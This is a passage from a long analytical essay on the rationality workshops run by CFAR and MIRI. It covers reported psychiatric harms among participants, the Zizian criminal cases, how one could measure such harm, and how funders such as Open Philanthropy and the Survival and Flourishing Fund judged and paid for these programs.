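Another reader suggested an explanation in which both sides were partly right. Many people in the community thought of themselves as good because they worked on AI alignment or effective altruism, and Vassar argued persuasively that much of this work was worthless. Someone with a hobby, a family and an ordinary job could dismiss that argument, but someone whose sense of being good depended entirely on the work might conclude that they were evil. If so, the episode required both a community that made people vulnerable and critics who upset them. This is a guess from an online comment, but it fits Taylor's belief that she was evil better than either explanation alone.

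A pseudonymous commenter disputed Alexander's explanation, saying that at least four people who had worked with MIRI or CFAR in some capacity had psychotic episodes without having listened to Vassar. Someone who knew CFAR well replied that several of the commenter's claims seemed flatly false and that they didn't know who these four people were. The first commenter also described staff who looked down on outsiders and spent nearly all their time with each other. A former CFAR employee said this was nothing like their experience, and that their friendships outside the community had grown stronger while they worked there. Nobody gave names, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

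Taylor responded at greater length that December in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). Before Alexander commented on her first post, readers' votes had given it more than 200 points. It had since fallen to 61, while his comment had risen to 382. Alexander had clearly persuaded the forum, but he had admitted knowing little about the people involved, and many of the voters must have known just as little. He had also since become less certain.

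They also disagreed about what friends should do when someone starts talking about demons. Taylor thought that people who could discuss such ideas openly, as they could at Leverage, got more support and were less likely to end up in a hospital. Alexander thought MIRI had been right to worry and, as he read her account, to steer her toward ordinary treatment. His view matches ordinary medical advice. But Taylor felt she had mainly learned to comply in the hospital, which may explain why she wished her friends had done more.

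### What CFAR admitted

Well before Taylor wrote, Salamon had been trying to work out how CFAR's methods could hurt people. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020), she distinguished two kinds of tinkering with the mind. In the first, you learn how something outside you works, as a child learns about wood and knives by whittling a stick. In the second, a process gets better at keeping information from you. A tutor, for example, may get better at making students nod, until neither side notices that the students haven't understood. People can do this to each other without intending to.

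CFAR wanted people to stop rejecting ideas just because they sounded absurd, to accept evidence that respectable people ignored, and to let a new belief change the rest of their thinking. A student with these skills is more likely to take AI risk seriously. She may also start to question whether to save for a pension, whether to have children, and whether it's wrong to spend an evening on a hobby. The instinct to dismiss strange ideas makes people miss some true ones, but it also protects them from being talked into things, so anyone who teaches people to suppress it needs to give them another safeguard.

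Salamon described CFAR as an attempt to build a bridge between common sense and the prospect of world-changing AI, so that people could think about such AI without losing their common sense. She considered her distinction "almost necessary" for developing psychological techniques that help rather than harm, and wished she'd had it when CFAR was founded. When the essay appeared on 16 January 2020, CFAR had been teaching such techniques for about eight years. The workshops stopped only weeks later, so CFAR had little chance to try out what she had learned. She later said she wasn't fully satisfied with the distinction.

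CFAR made two other admissions in its December 2019 progress report, the first about Brent Dill. CFAR wrote that it had spent significant time investigating its "mistakes with regard to Brent" and had then reformed its rules on hiring, admissions and conduct. It added this passage on 29 December, more than a week after publishing the report. It didn't explain what the mistakes were or what the new rules required. The rules it changed suggest that the mistakes involved who could work at or attend its programs, but a parent or prospective guest could not tell from the report whether the reforms were good enough.

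The second was burnout. Five of the 13 long-term employees who had left by then gave it as a substantial reason. CFAR explained that staff spent about a third of their working days at workshops, where they worked nearly all their waking hours and sometimes stayed up late to deal with a sudden problem. It was considering a schedule of three-month sprints with a month off after each. One reader suggested hiring more people to handle logistics, but a former employee replied that logistics had little to do with the burnout. That employee had taken over from someone who burned out, and had then left "fairly burnt" in October 2018.

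Five out of 13 is a lot, but the figure covers only people who left, and those who stayed were presumably less likely to be exhausted. There is also no figure for similar jobs, such as running a summer camp or a small startup. The figure is better evidence about running the workshops than about attending one. But tired instructors are probably worse at noticing when a guest is in trouble, which matters when guests have just spent an afternoon on their worst problems.

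By October 2021, CFAR had moved toward paying people by the hour and letting them run their own projects. Salamon wrote that it was also taking more care not to organize people into "a common imagined narrative one must pretend to believe". The second change addresses Taylor's complaint about pressure to agree quite directly, although CFAR was running few programs by then.

### The Zizians

The Ziz Alexander mentioned is Ziz LaSota. Newspapers call the people around her the Zizians. Those people don't use the name, and they reject the idea that they form a group with a leader. Investigators have linked them to six violent deaths between 2022 and 2025, including those of two associates of the group.

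Few connections to the workshops are known. LaSota attended several CFAR events. Salamon tried to keep her out of a later fellowship, probably the summer fellows program, because of her strange beliefs and her behavior at earlier events, but a committee overruled Salamon. After more staff raised concerns, CFAR stopped inviting LaSota. Ophelia Bauckholt, who died in a shootout in Vermont in January 2025, had attended a CFAR event in 2019.

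In November 2019, LaSota and three others protested at a CFAR event at a retreat in Occidental, California. Some wore masks and robes, and they handed out pamphlets attacking MIRI and CFAR. Police wrongly believed the protesters had a gun. Children were staying at the site for an unrelated reason, and the police sent in a SWAT team. The protesters accused people at CFAR of making a false report. According to Taylor, the camp's administrators called the police that day, though a CFAR executive had called them about the group before. The protesters sued Sonoma County over their treatment, and the court dismissed the case.

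The criminal cases stood as follows in November 2026.

| Event | Criminal case | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Protest in Occidental, November 2019 | Police arrested four people | One pleaded no contest to misdemeanors |
| Alleged attack on landlord Curtis Lind in California, November 2022 | Two people face murder charges because Lind shot and killed an associate of theirs, Emma Borhanian | Trial due in January 2027 |
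| Deaths of Richard and Rita Zajko in Pennsylvania, December 2022 | Their daughter Michelle faces murder charges | No trial yet |
| Killing of Lind, January 2025 | One person faces a murder charge | No conviction reported |
| Killing of Border Patrol agent David Maland in Vermont, January 2025 | One person faces a murder charge and has pleaded not guilty | Pretrial hearings |
| Arrests in Maryland, February 2025 | LaSota and Michelle Zajko face charges including gun offenses | No trial yet |

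The no-contest plea seems to have led to the only conviction. The person who entered it says she cut off contact with the others in 2022, and reporters have not linked her to any of the killings. No court has convicted anyone over the six deaths. According to ClickOrlando, seven people with ties to the group were in jail in three states in early 2026, and none had gone to trial.

In the most recent murder charge, a Pennsylvania district attorney charged Michelle Zajko in June 2026 and said she had not acted alone (Associated Press, 2026). In a 20-page handwritten statement, Zajko had denied killing her parents, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ex-Delco woman linked to extremist group denies killing her parents* (2025). Her Maryland case and LaSota's were still pending, according to VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026).

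Even if prosecutors prove everything they allege, this would be weak evidence that the workshops caused harm. Estimates of the number of CFAR guests range from 1,300 to 1,900, and the press has connected only a handful of people with both CFAR and this group. LaSota had turned against CFAR at least three years before the first death. Zajko began talking to LaSota in 2022, two years after the regular workshops stopped. Salamon has compared the group's beliefs to those of a doomsday cult, and other rationalists were warning people about the group by name soon after the protest.

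Critics can fairly reply that the group's members drew on MIRI's decision theory and on the belief that a few unusually determined people might have to save the world. CFAR's events also brought together people who took such ideas very seriously. Salamon had been worried about LaSota before the fellowship, but the committee let LaSota come anyway. That decision can look like a mistake in hindsight, though the committee couldn't have known what prosecutors would later allege. It did have to decide how much strange behavior a program full of young people could safely accept.

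### Did the programs cause the harm?

Nobody knows how often serious harm happened to participants or to similar people who did not attend, and we would need both rates to judge whether the programs caused harm.

Taylor's account includes at least four people who went into psychiatric hospitals, counting herself. Whether that number is alarming depends on the size of the group. If we assume, for illustration, that one young adult in 2,000 has a first psychotic episode serious enough for a hospital each year, we would expect fewer than one case over three years in a group of 500, and four or more would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. In a group of 3,000, we would expect four or five cases over the same period. The Bay Area rationalist community had no clear boundary, so it is hard to say which comparison applies. People also tend to notice the cases first and define the group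 around them afterwards.

The circle may not have been typical either. CFAR's guests were in their mid-twenties on average, when serious mental illness often first appears. People who already worry about whether they are good may be especially drawn to a place that teaches self-improvement and offers a chance to save the world. Taylor thought the group around LaSota had attracted unusually scrupulous people and done nothing to calm them. She also suspected that MIRI would not have hired her if she had been better at trusting her own judgment over an organization's. If so, some of the people most likely to be harmed were also more likely to be selected.

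Even if the workshops tended to attract anxious and scrupulous people, that doesn't settle who was responsible for any harm. The organizers can't be blamed for who was drawn to the workshops, but if they knew such people would come, they had more reason to ask about anxiety and scrupulosity on the application form and to make it easy to skip an exercise.

Defenders of the programs have stronger arguments than selection alone. Participants rated the workshops highly, and those in CFAR's longitudinal study were slightly more emotionally stable a year later. If AI might kill everyone, someone also has to tell the people who could help. Some of them will be frightened however they hear it, and they may cope better while staying with people who have thought about it for years than reading about it alone online.

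The last argument is the strongest, but it only justifies telling people about the risk, not having the same person teach a guest, hear about her private problems and help decide whether to hire her. MIRI could have told people everything it believed about AI and still interviewed them somewhere else.

The study of emotional stability can't rule out rare harm, because it reported averages. If two of the 135 people who answered the second survey had each worsened by three standard deviations, the group's average would have fallen by only about 0.04, while the reported gain was 0.13. Another 61 people never answered the second survey, and they might well have included someone who had just left a psychiatric hospital. The study also ended before the period Taylor described, and before AIRCS existed.

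Defenders who dismiss the harms for lack of a comparison group should be just as strict about the 15 careers that CFAR partly credited to workshops. A critic could use CFAR's standard to find that the community played a "non-trivial" role in Taylor's breakdown, since she has explained in detail how it did. The evidence for the careers is somewhat better, because CFAR at least counted the researchers it examined.

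### What would settle it

A randomized trial would not have helped much. To have a good chance of detecting even a fivefold increase in a rare harm, from one person in 500 to one in 100, CFAR would have needed about 1,450 people in each group, which is more than all the alumni it had by 2020.

Following up with every participant would have been more useful. If CFAR had followed 300 participants for two years and found that none had come to serious harm, it could have been fairly confident that the rate was below one in 100. If it had found six who had, it would have known long before 2021 that something was wrong, whatever the cause. Someone outside CFAR would have needed to ask, because participants hoping for a job at MIRI would be unlikely to tell people close to MIRI that the workshop had made them ill.

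Every program admits some people who then can't come because of an exam, a visa or a family wedding. They are a natural comparison group because they had the same reasons for applying and passed the same selection as those who attended. An independent researcher could still write to both groups and ask about hospital stays, lost jobs and broken friendships, as well as what went well.

What people did after the workshop is just as important. If those who went home were fine, and the trouble was mostly among those who moved to Berkeley to live and work with people they had met at the workshop, then the harm probably came from the life that followed rather than the four days of classes. Taylor's account suggests this, but Taylor is only one person, and one who stayed.

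## How funders judged the programs and what they paid for next

Funders had to decide whether to keep paying for the workshops without knowing what had become of most participants. Some funders published their reasons, but others published only the amounts they gave, which are harder to interpret. A funder may stop paying for a program it admires because someone else has offered to pay, or may support an organization for work other than its workshops.

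### Open Philanthropy and CFAR

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $1,035,000 over two years, even though it considered CFAR's management and operations below the standard it normally expected. As examples of what the workshops might achieve, it cited the Future of Life Institute, MIRI's recruits from the first summer fellows program, and Wave, a startup that made it cheaper to send money abroad. Wave's founder had described CFAR as influential in the company's success.

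CFAR planned to spend about 70 percent of Open Philanthropy's money, $720,000, on improving its own operations, including better salaries, an executive assistant, operations staff and outside accountants. Only $100,000 was for scholarships for workshop participants. Most of the rest went to EuroSPARC, the pilot of the European summer camp. CFAR's 2015 winter fundraiser had gone badly and left it with very small reserves, so Open Philanthropy was partly betting that CFAR was badly run because it was short of money.

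Open Philanthropy also worried that CFAR might mainly attract people with no background in AI, and it was very unsure how valuable such people would be. Before renewing the grant, it wanted CFAR to publish measures of its impact, especially changes in alumni's plans, and to improve its accounts and its reports to donors. It also planned to ask whether scholarship holders would have come without the money. If Tom, the invented programmer, would have paid the $3,900 fee himself, a scholarship would only have saved him money.

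CFAR published its alumni survey in December 2017, and a month later Open Philanthropy renewed its funding with $1,000,000 over two years. In *Center for Applied Rationality* (2018), Open Philanthropy reported that CFAR had largely met its milestones for organizational improvement. It said it would now judge CFAR mainly on whether CFAR provided "adequate evidence" that its programs led to better careers.

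CFAR published its count of 15 researchers in December 2019, but apparently never published the fuller data it had promised. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $375,000 in what it called an "exit grant", a funder's last payment before it ends its support. The money would cover about a year of operations. Open Philanthropy didn't say why it was leaving or whether CFAR had provided the evidence it asked for in 2018.

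CFAR may have failed the test, which would fit the missing data, but it may also have shown Open Philanthropy evidence in private, as it did with another funder in 2019. The pandemic had also stopped the workshops. In its own survey that fall, Open Philanthropy found that CFAR had influenced a fair number of people it thought highly of. Claire Zabel worked on both the survey and the exit grant. Open Philanthropy may have believed that CFAR did a lot of good between 2012 and 2018 and still not have wanted to fund its next two years.

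### SPARC kept its funding for longer

SPARC's first grant came slightly earlier, in May 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality* (2016) lists it as $304,000 over two years, on top of about $30,000 a year from the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy's main reservation was again about CFAR, which would supervise the logistics manager the grant helped pay for.

Open Philanthropy renewed its support for SPARC in 2018 with $560,000. The next grant, in August 2022, was the largest, at $700,000. Open Philanthropy had doubts about CFAR as an organization and had given it an exit grant two years earlier, but it still funded SPARC through CFAR, which was the camp's legal home at the time.

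| Date | Recipient | Amount | Average per year | What Open Philanthropy hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | SPARC | $304,000 | $152,000 | Students more aware of effective altruism and AI risk |
| 2016 | CFAR | $1,035,000 | $517,500 | A better-run CFAR and alumni in valuable work |
| January 2018 | CFAR | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | Evidence of better careers |
| 2018 | SPARC | $560,000 | $280,000 | Students more aware of effective altruism |
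| 2020 | CFAR | $375,000 | $375,000 | About a year of operations (exit grant) |
| August 2022 | SPARC | $700,000 | $350,000 | Students working on effective altruist and longtermist ideas |
| August 2024 | SPARC | $180,000 | not stated | Operational support (exit grant) |

The 2022 wording comes from *Center for Applied Rationality* (2022) by Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Open Philanthropy's *SPARC* (2024) describes a camp where students develop reasoning skills, but it no longer states the earlier hope and doesn't explain why.

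These pages are short, so small changes in wording may mean little, but the amounts are more informative. Open Philanthropy more than doubled its yearly support for SPARC between 2016 and 2022, although nobody had published a follow-up of the students. It probably still judged the camp as it had in 2016, by the talent of the students and its opinion of the instructors. Those criteria are reasonable when students are seventeen, but by 2022 the first class was in its late twenties, old enough for their careers to be assessed too.

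### The Long-Term Future Fund and the case for trust

The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and has a small group of managers choose the grants, explained its reasoning at much greater length when it gave CFAR $150,000 in April 2019. Oliver Habryka, who wrote up the decision, thought the workshops had drawn people into work on existential risk and made others better at it. But he cared most that they had taught a whole community the same standards of good reasoning. He argued that the case for AI risk is hard to test by experiment, so it needed an audience used to judging arguments by logic and by models of how technology develops.

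Habryka also had serious doubts about CFAR. Its founding staff had left or, in Anna Salamon's case, seemed less involved, though after talking to her he was no longer sure of that. He expected organizations to get a lot worse when their founding staff left or became less involved. The remaining staff didn't seem to him excited by the introductory workshops, which he considered one of the best things CFAR did, and seemed more interested in personal productivity than in finding out what was true.

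Habryka recommended the $150,000 grant anyway, partly because CFAR might otherwise have had to let many of its staff go. CFAR had skipped its fundraiser the previous fall because it wanted to investigate a past decision before asking for donations. A dispute panel it had set up had been involved in that decision, which CFAR came to see as a serious mistake. The grant was meant to keep CFAR going until the next grant round, when Habryka hoped to know more.

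In that round he recommended another $150,000. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report, a private donor offered to pay instead, so the fund withdrew its recommendation. The fund's payments therefore show only one grant to CFAR, even though it was still willing to support the organization.

CFAR said in its application that 27 percent of the people at a 2019 Future of Life Institute conference on AI had been to one of its workshops. It also listed 24 graduates who had later decided to work on AI safety. Sixteen were at MIRI, three on OpenAI's safety team, two at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and one each at Ought, Open Philanthropy and DeepMind. Because two thirds were at MIRI, the value of CFAR's recruiting depended heavily on the value of MIRI's research, which had disappointed Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016. CFAR estimated how much difference it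 had made to each person, but only in a confidential part of the application.

Habryka said he found CFAR hard to evaluate, and thought this was partly deliberate. He compared it with the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys and distributes bednets. A donor can check whether the nets arrived. If the foundation instead did whatever its staff thought best, perhaps medical research one year and political campaigning the next, a donor would have to judge the staff. Habryka thought CFAR was more like this second kind of charity, and that forcing it to choose a simple measure of success could do harm, because people start to work for whatever gets measured.

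So he relied on trust instead. He had learned a lot from Salamon about long-term planning and had made some of his own best decisions at CFAR events. He had disclosed in April that he was technically a CFAR employee because CFAR provided operational support to LessWrong, where he worked. He expected his evidence to convince few other people, and thought CFAR should have been somewhat easier to judge.

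His argument is a good reason to let CFAR choose its own projects, but a weaker reason for it not to report how they turned out. CFAR could have run any workshops it liked and still published what its alumni did next, with names removed. Elsewhere in the same report, Habryka gave little weight to about sixty testimonials that a productivity coach had supplied, because none contained a criticism. By that standard, CFAR's case studies of successful alumni shouldn't count for much either.

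Also, only funders who know the people involved can rely on trust. Habryka could ask Salamon what she was planning, but a donor in another city, or a student deciding whether to spend a week with CFAR, had to rely on what the organization published.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the amounts of its grants but almost no reasons for them. Most of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. A changing group of independent assessors recommends the grants.

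CFAR received $260,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019, $254,000 in the second half of 2020, and $1,207,000 in the first half of 2021. The 2021 grant was larger than any single grant from Open Philanthropy, and it came when the regular workshops had been closed for about a year. Tallinn almost certainly wasn't paying for a busy program of workshops. My guess is that he may have wanted to give the staff time to work out what to do next. The fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) explains that any one assessor could veto the group's endorsement of a grant. Nobody vetoed this one, then, but that doesn't mean every assessor thought the workshops had worked.

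CFAR also received money on behalf of other projects, including $1,055,000 for LessWrong in the same round. Counting everything that passed through CFAR's accounts would nearly double the fund's apparent support for CFAR that spring.

The fund recommended $450,000 for CFAR in late 2022, then nothing until 2026, when Tallinn's share was $5,000, the top price of one place at a new CFAR workshop. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune is behind Good Ventures, helped Tallinn fund many of that year's grants but not this one. CFAR may not have applied in the years between. But Tallinn's giving fell from $1.2 million in one year to $5,000 five years later, probably because he changed his mind about something or saw the organization change.

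### Programs built around a research project

In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund also paid for AI Safety Camp, whose organizers thought that MIRI's summer fellows program had too few places and was too centered on the United States. Their fourth camp would begin with three or four days in which participants chose projects and formed teams. The teams would then work online for several weeks on a specific research question and meet for a retreat of six or seven days. The organizers wanted 25 to 30 participants and promised mentoring afterwards.

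The applicants credited the earlier camps with two conference papers, several pieces of software and about ten blog posts. They also thought the camps had led several people to enter the field sooner, but warned that it was hard to tell what would have happened without them. The fund gave them $41,000, although Habryka was less certain about this grant than about any other he recommended in that round. Everyone at the second camp had produced something he could look at, but he couldn't find comments on any of this work from alignment researchers. He worried that the participants were getting too little help from experienced people.

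Habryka could make that criticism because there was work to evaluate. Outsiders can check a proof that Priya, the invented topologist, spends two months on, but they have nothing to read if she leaves a four-day CFAR workshop with a clearer idea of what she wants.

Participants in MATS, where Evan Hubinger is a mentor, stay for months instead of days, work with a named mentor, and are expected to produce research. This avoids a problem at AIRCS, MIRI's workshops for programmers. In the comments on CFAR's 2025 announcement, a former AIRCS staff member recalled how callous it could feel to have deep personal conversations with guests for days and then decide fairly quickly, in a staff meeting, that they hadn't made the cut. A MATS mentor can judge participants on months of research, including the weeks when nothing worked, without needing to know about their personal lives. Participants can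 also find out whether they like the work before giving up a PhD to pursue it.

The longer format takes up a lot of a researcher's time. Someone who is merely curious about AI safety may not be able to leave a job for three months to find out more, so a long weekend suits them better.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $442,000 for MATS and its London branch in late 2023, $639,000 in 2024 and $289,000 in 2025. Its list for 2026 has no grant to MATS so far. As with CFAR, the gap doesn't show that anyone thought less of the program, because MATS may have found other funding or not applied.

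### Do the newer surveys answer the old question?

MATS has published surveys of its alumni, which makes it easier to judge than most of the earlier programs. But only 46 percent of alumni responded to the survey behind its 2024 analysis, roughly the same share as answered CFAR's in 2017. If 80 percent of the respondents to such a survey worked in AI safety, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 37 percent, if none of the others did, to 91 percent, if all of them did. The true share is probably in the upper half of that range, but people who are proud of their jobs may well be more likely to reply.

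Even a perfect response rate wouldn't establish whether participants would have entered the field without the program. The longer format may make this harder to judge, because anyone who gives up several months to do alignment research and persuades a mentor to take them on was probably already heading into the field, like Tom.

Long programs make it easier to judge whether a participant's work depended on the program. Priya may not know how her life would have gone if she had never heard of MATS, but she can probably say whether she would have written a particular paper without her mentor. She could still be wrong, but she is judging a few months of work that she remembers well.

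Selective programs also have a comparison group that nobody needs to create, namely the applicants who only just missed a place. Suppose each of 40 mentors ranks the applicants, and a researcher later looks up the last person each mentor accepted and the first person each turned down. Two years on, 30 of the 40 who got in are working on AI safety, and so are 22 of the 40 who didn't. A simple count of alumni would credit the program with 30 researchers. The comparison suggests that it added about eight. (All of these numbers are invented.)

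The estimate of eight could still be too high, because the accepted applicants were ranked slightly higher and a rejection might discourage someone who would otherwise have kept trying. But the researcher could look most people up online, as BlueDot did for its course, instead of depending on who answers a survey. CFAR could have done something similar with AIRCS, though it would have had to combine many workshops because each had only fifteen guests.

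### CFAR's return

CFAR ran experimental workshops in Prague in 2022, although people usually date its return to 2025. The Prague workshops were free because CFAR wanted everyone to feel they were building something together, not buying a product. In June 2025 it taught some of its material again at a summer camp, which CFAR's *June 2025 Experimental Mini-Workshop* describes as its first workshop-like event in some time. The two pilots that followed, in California and near Austin, were the first full workshops of the old type since the pandemic.

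CFAR went back to charging for its workshops. According to its announcement, people earning more than $170,000 a year pay $5,000, and those under 25 or earning less than $75,000 pay $2,000. Others pay an amount in between, and anyone who can't afford the fee can ask for help. CFAR pointed out that its old price of $3,900 would be about $5,500 in today's money, so even the top fee is lower than the old price.

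About 25 guests pay a total of $50,000 to $125,000 per workshop, and CFAR expects to roughly break even. If guests cover the costs, CFAR depends less on donors worried about AI risk and has less reason to produce recruits for anyone.

The format resembles that of the 2015 workshops, but Salamon wanted a different mood. She described a convention of hobbyists, where guests bring their own ideas and instructors don't present a single correct way to think. New classes cover subjects such as taking pride in good work and logging the times you surprise yourself. The second half is meant to help people fit what they have learned into their ordinary lives. Salamon kept the instructors part-time because she now thinks the job is healthier when mixed with other things.

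CFAR now also advises people with a history of mania or psychosis not to come, or at least to ask their psychiatrist first, and tells guests not to bring cannabis. When a reader objected that rationality workshops shouldn't be causing psychosis at all, Salamon replied that about 1,800 people had attended a CFAR event of four and a half days or more, and that she knew of two who had a full manic or psychotic episode during it or soon afterwards. One of them had taken cannabis from another guest. She also knew of one person who had an episode after being accepted but before attending.

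CFAR was right to make this kind of comparison, but three cases are far too few to show whether the workshops raise the risk. Salamon could count only the cases she had heard about, and she didn't say how many people were in the second group or how long they had waited. Her figures also leave out people who became ill long after their workshop, as Jessica Taylor did.

Duncan Sabien, who had worked at CFAR for three years, said in the comments that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. He believed some staff had put their own aims ahead of what was best for participants. He thought this had caused no problem for at least 95 percent of guests, but he expected the same people to do it again. He wouldn't give details, and another commenter objected that CFAR couldn't answer such a vague accusation.

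Salamon disagreed with him. She said she had always felt a duty of care toward guests, and had generally told people when she hoped to recruit them for AI safety. But she regretted how CFAR had encouraged people to adopt a shared story about what mattered, and she thought there had been too much of this in her recruiting for MIRI. She said she was no longer in "emergency mode" about AI, and expected this to make her a better host.

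CFAR's later publicity fits Salamon's statement that it no longer starts from the goal of recruiting. When CFAR announced its fall 2026 workshop, it promised a "mini-convention for rationalist hobbyists" and didn't mention AI careers. On its fundraising page, however, CFAR still tells donors that its early workshops helped prompt many people to move to the Bay Area and go into AI safety work.
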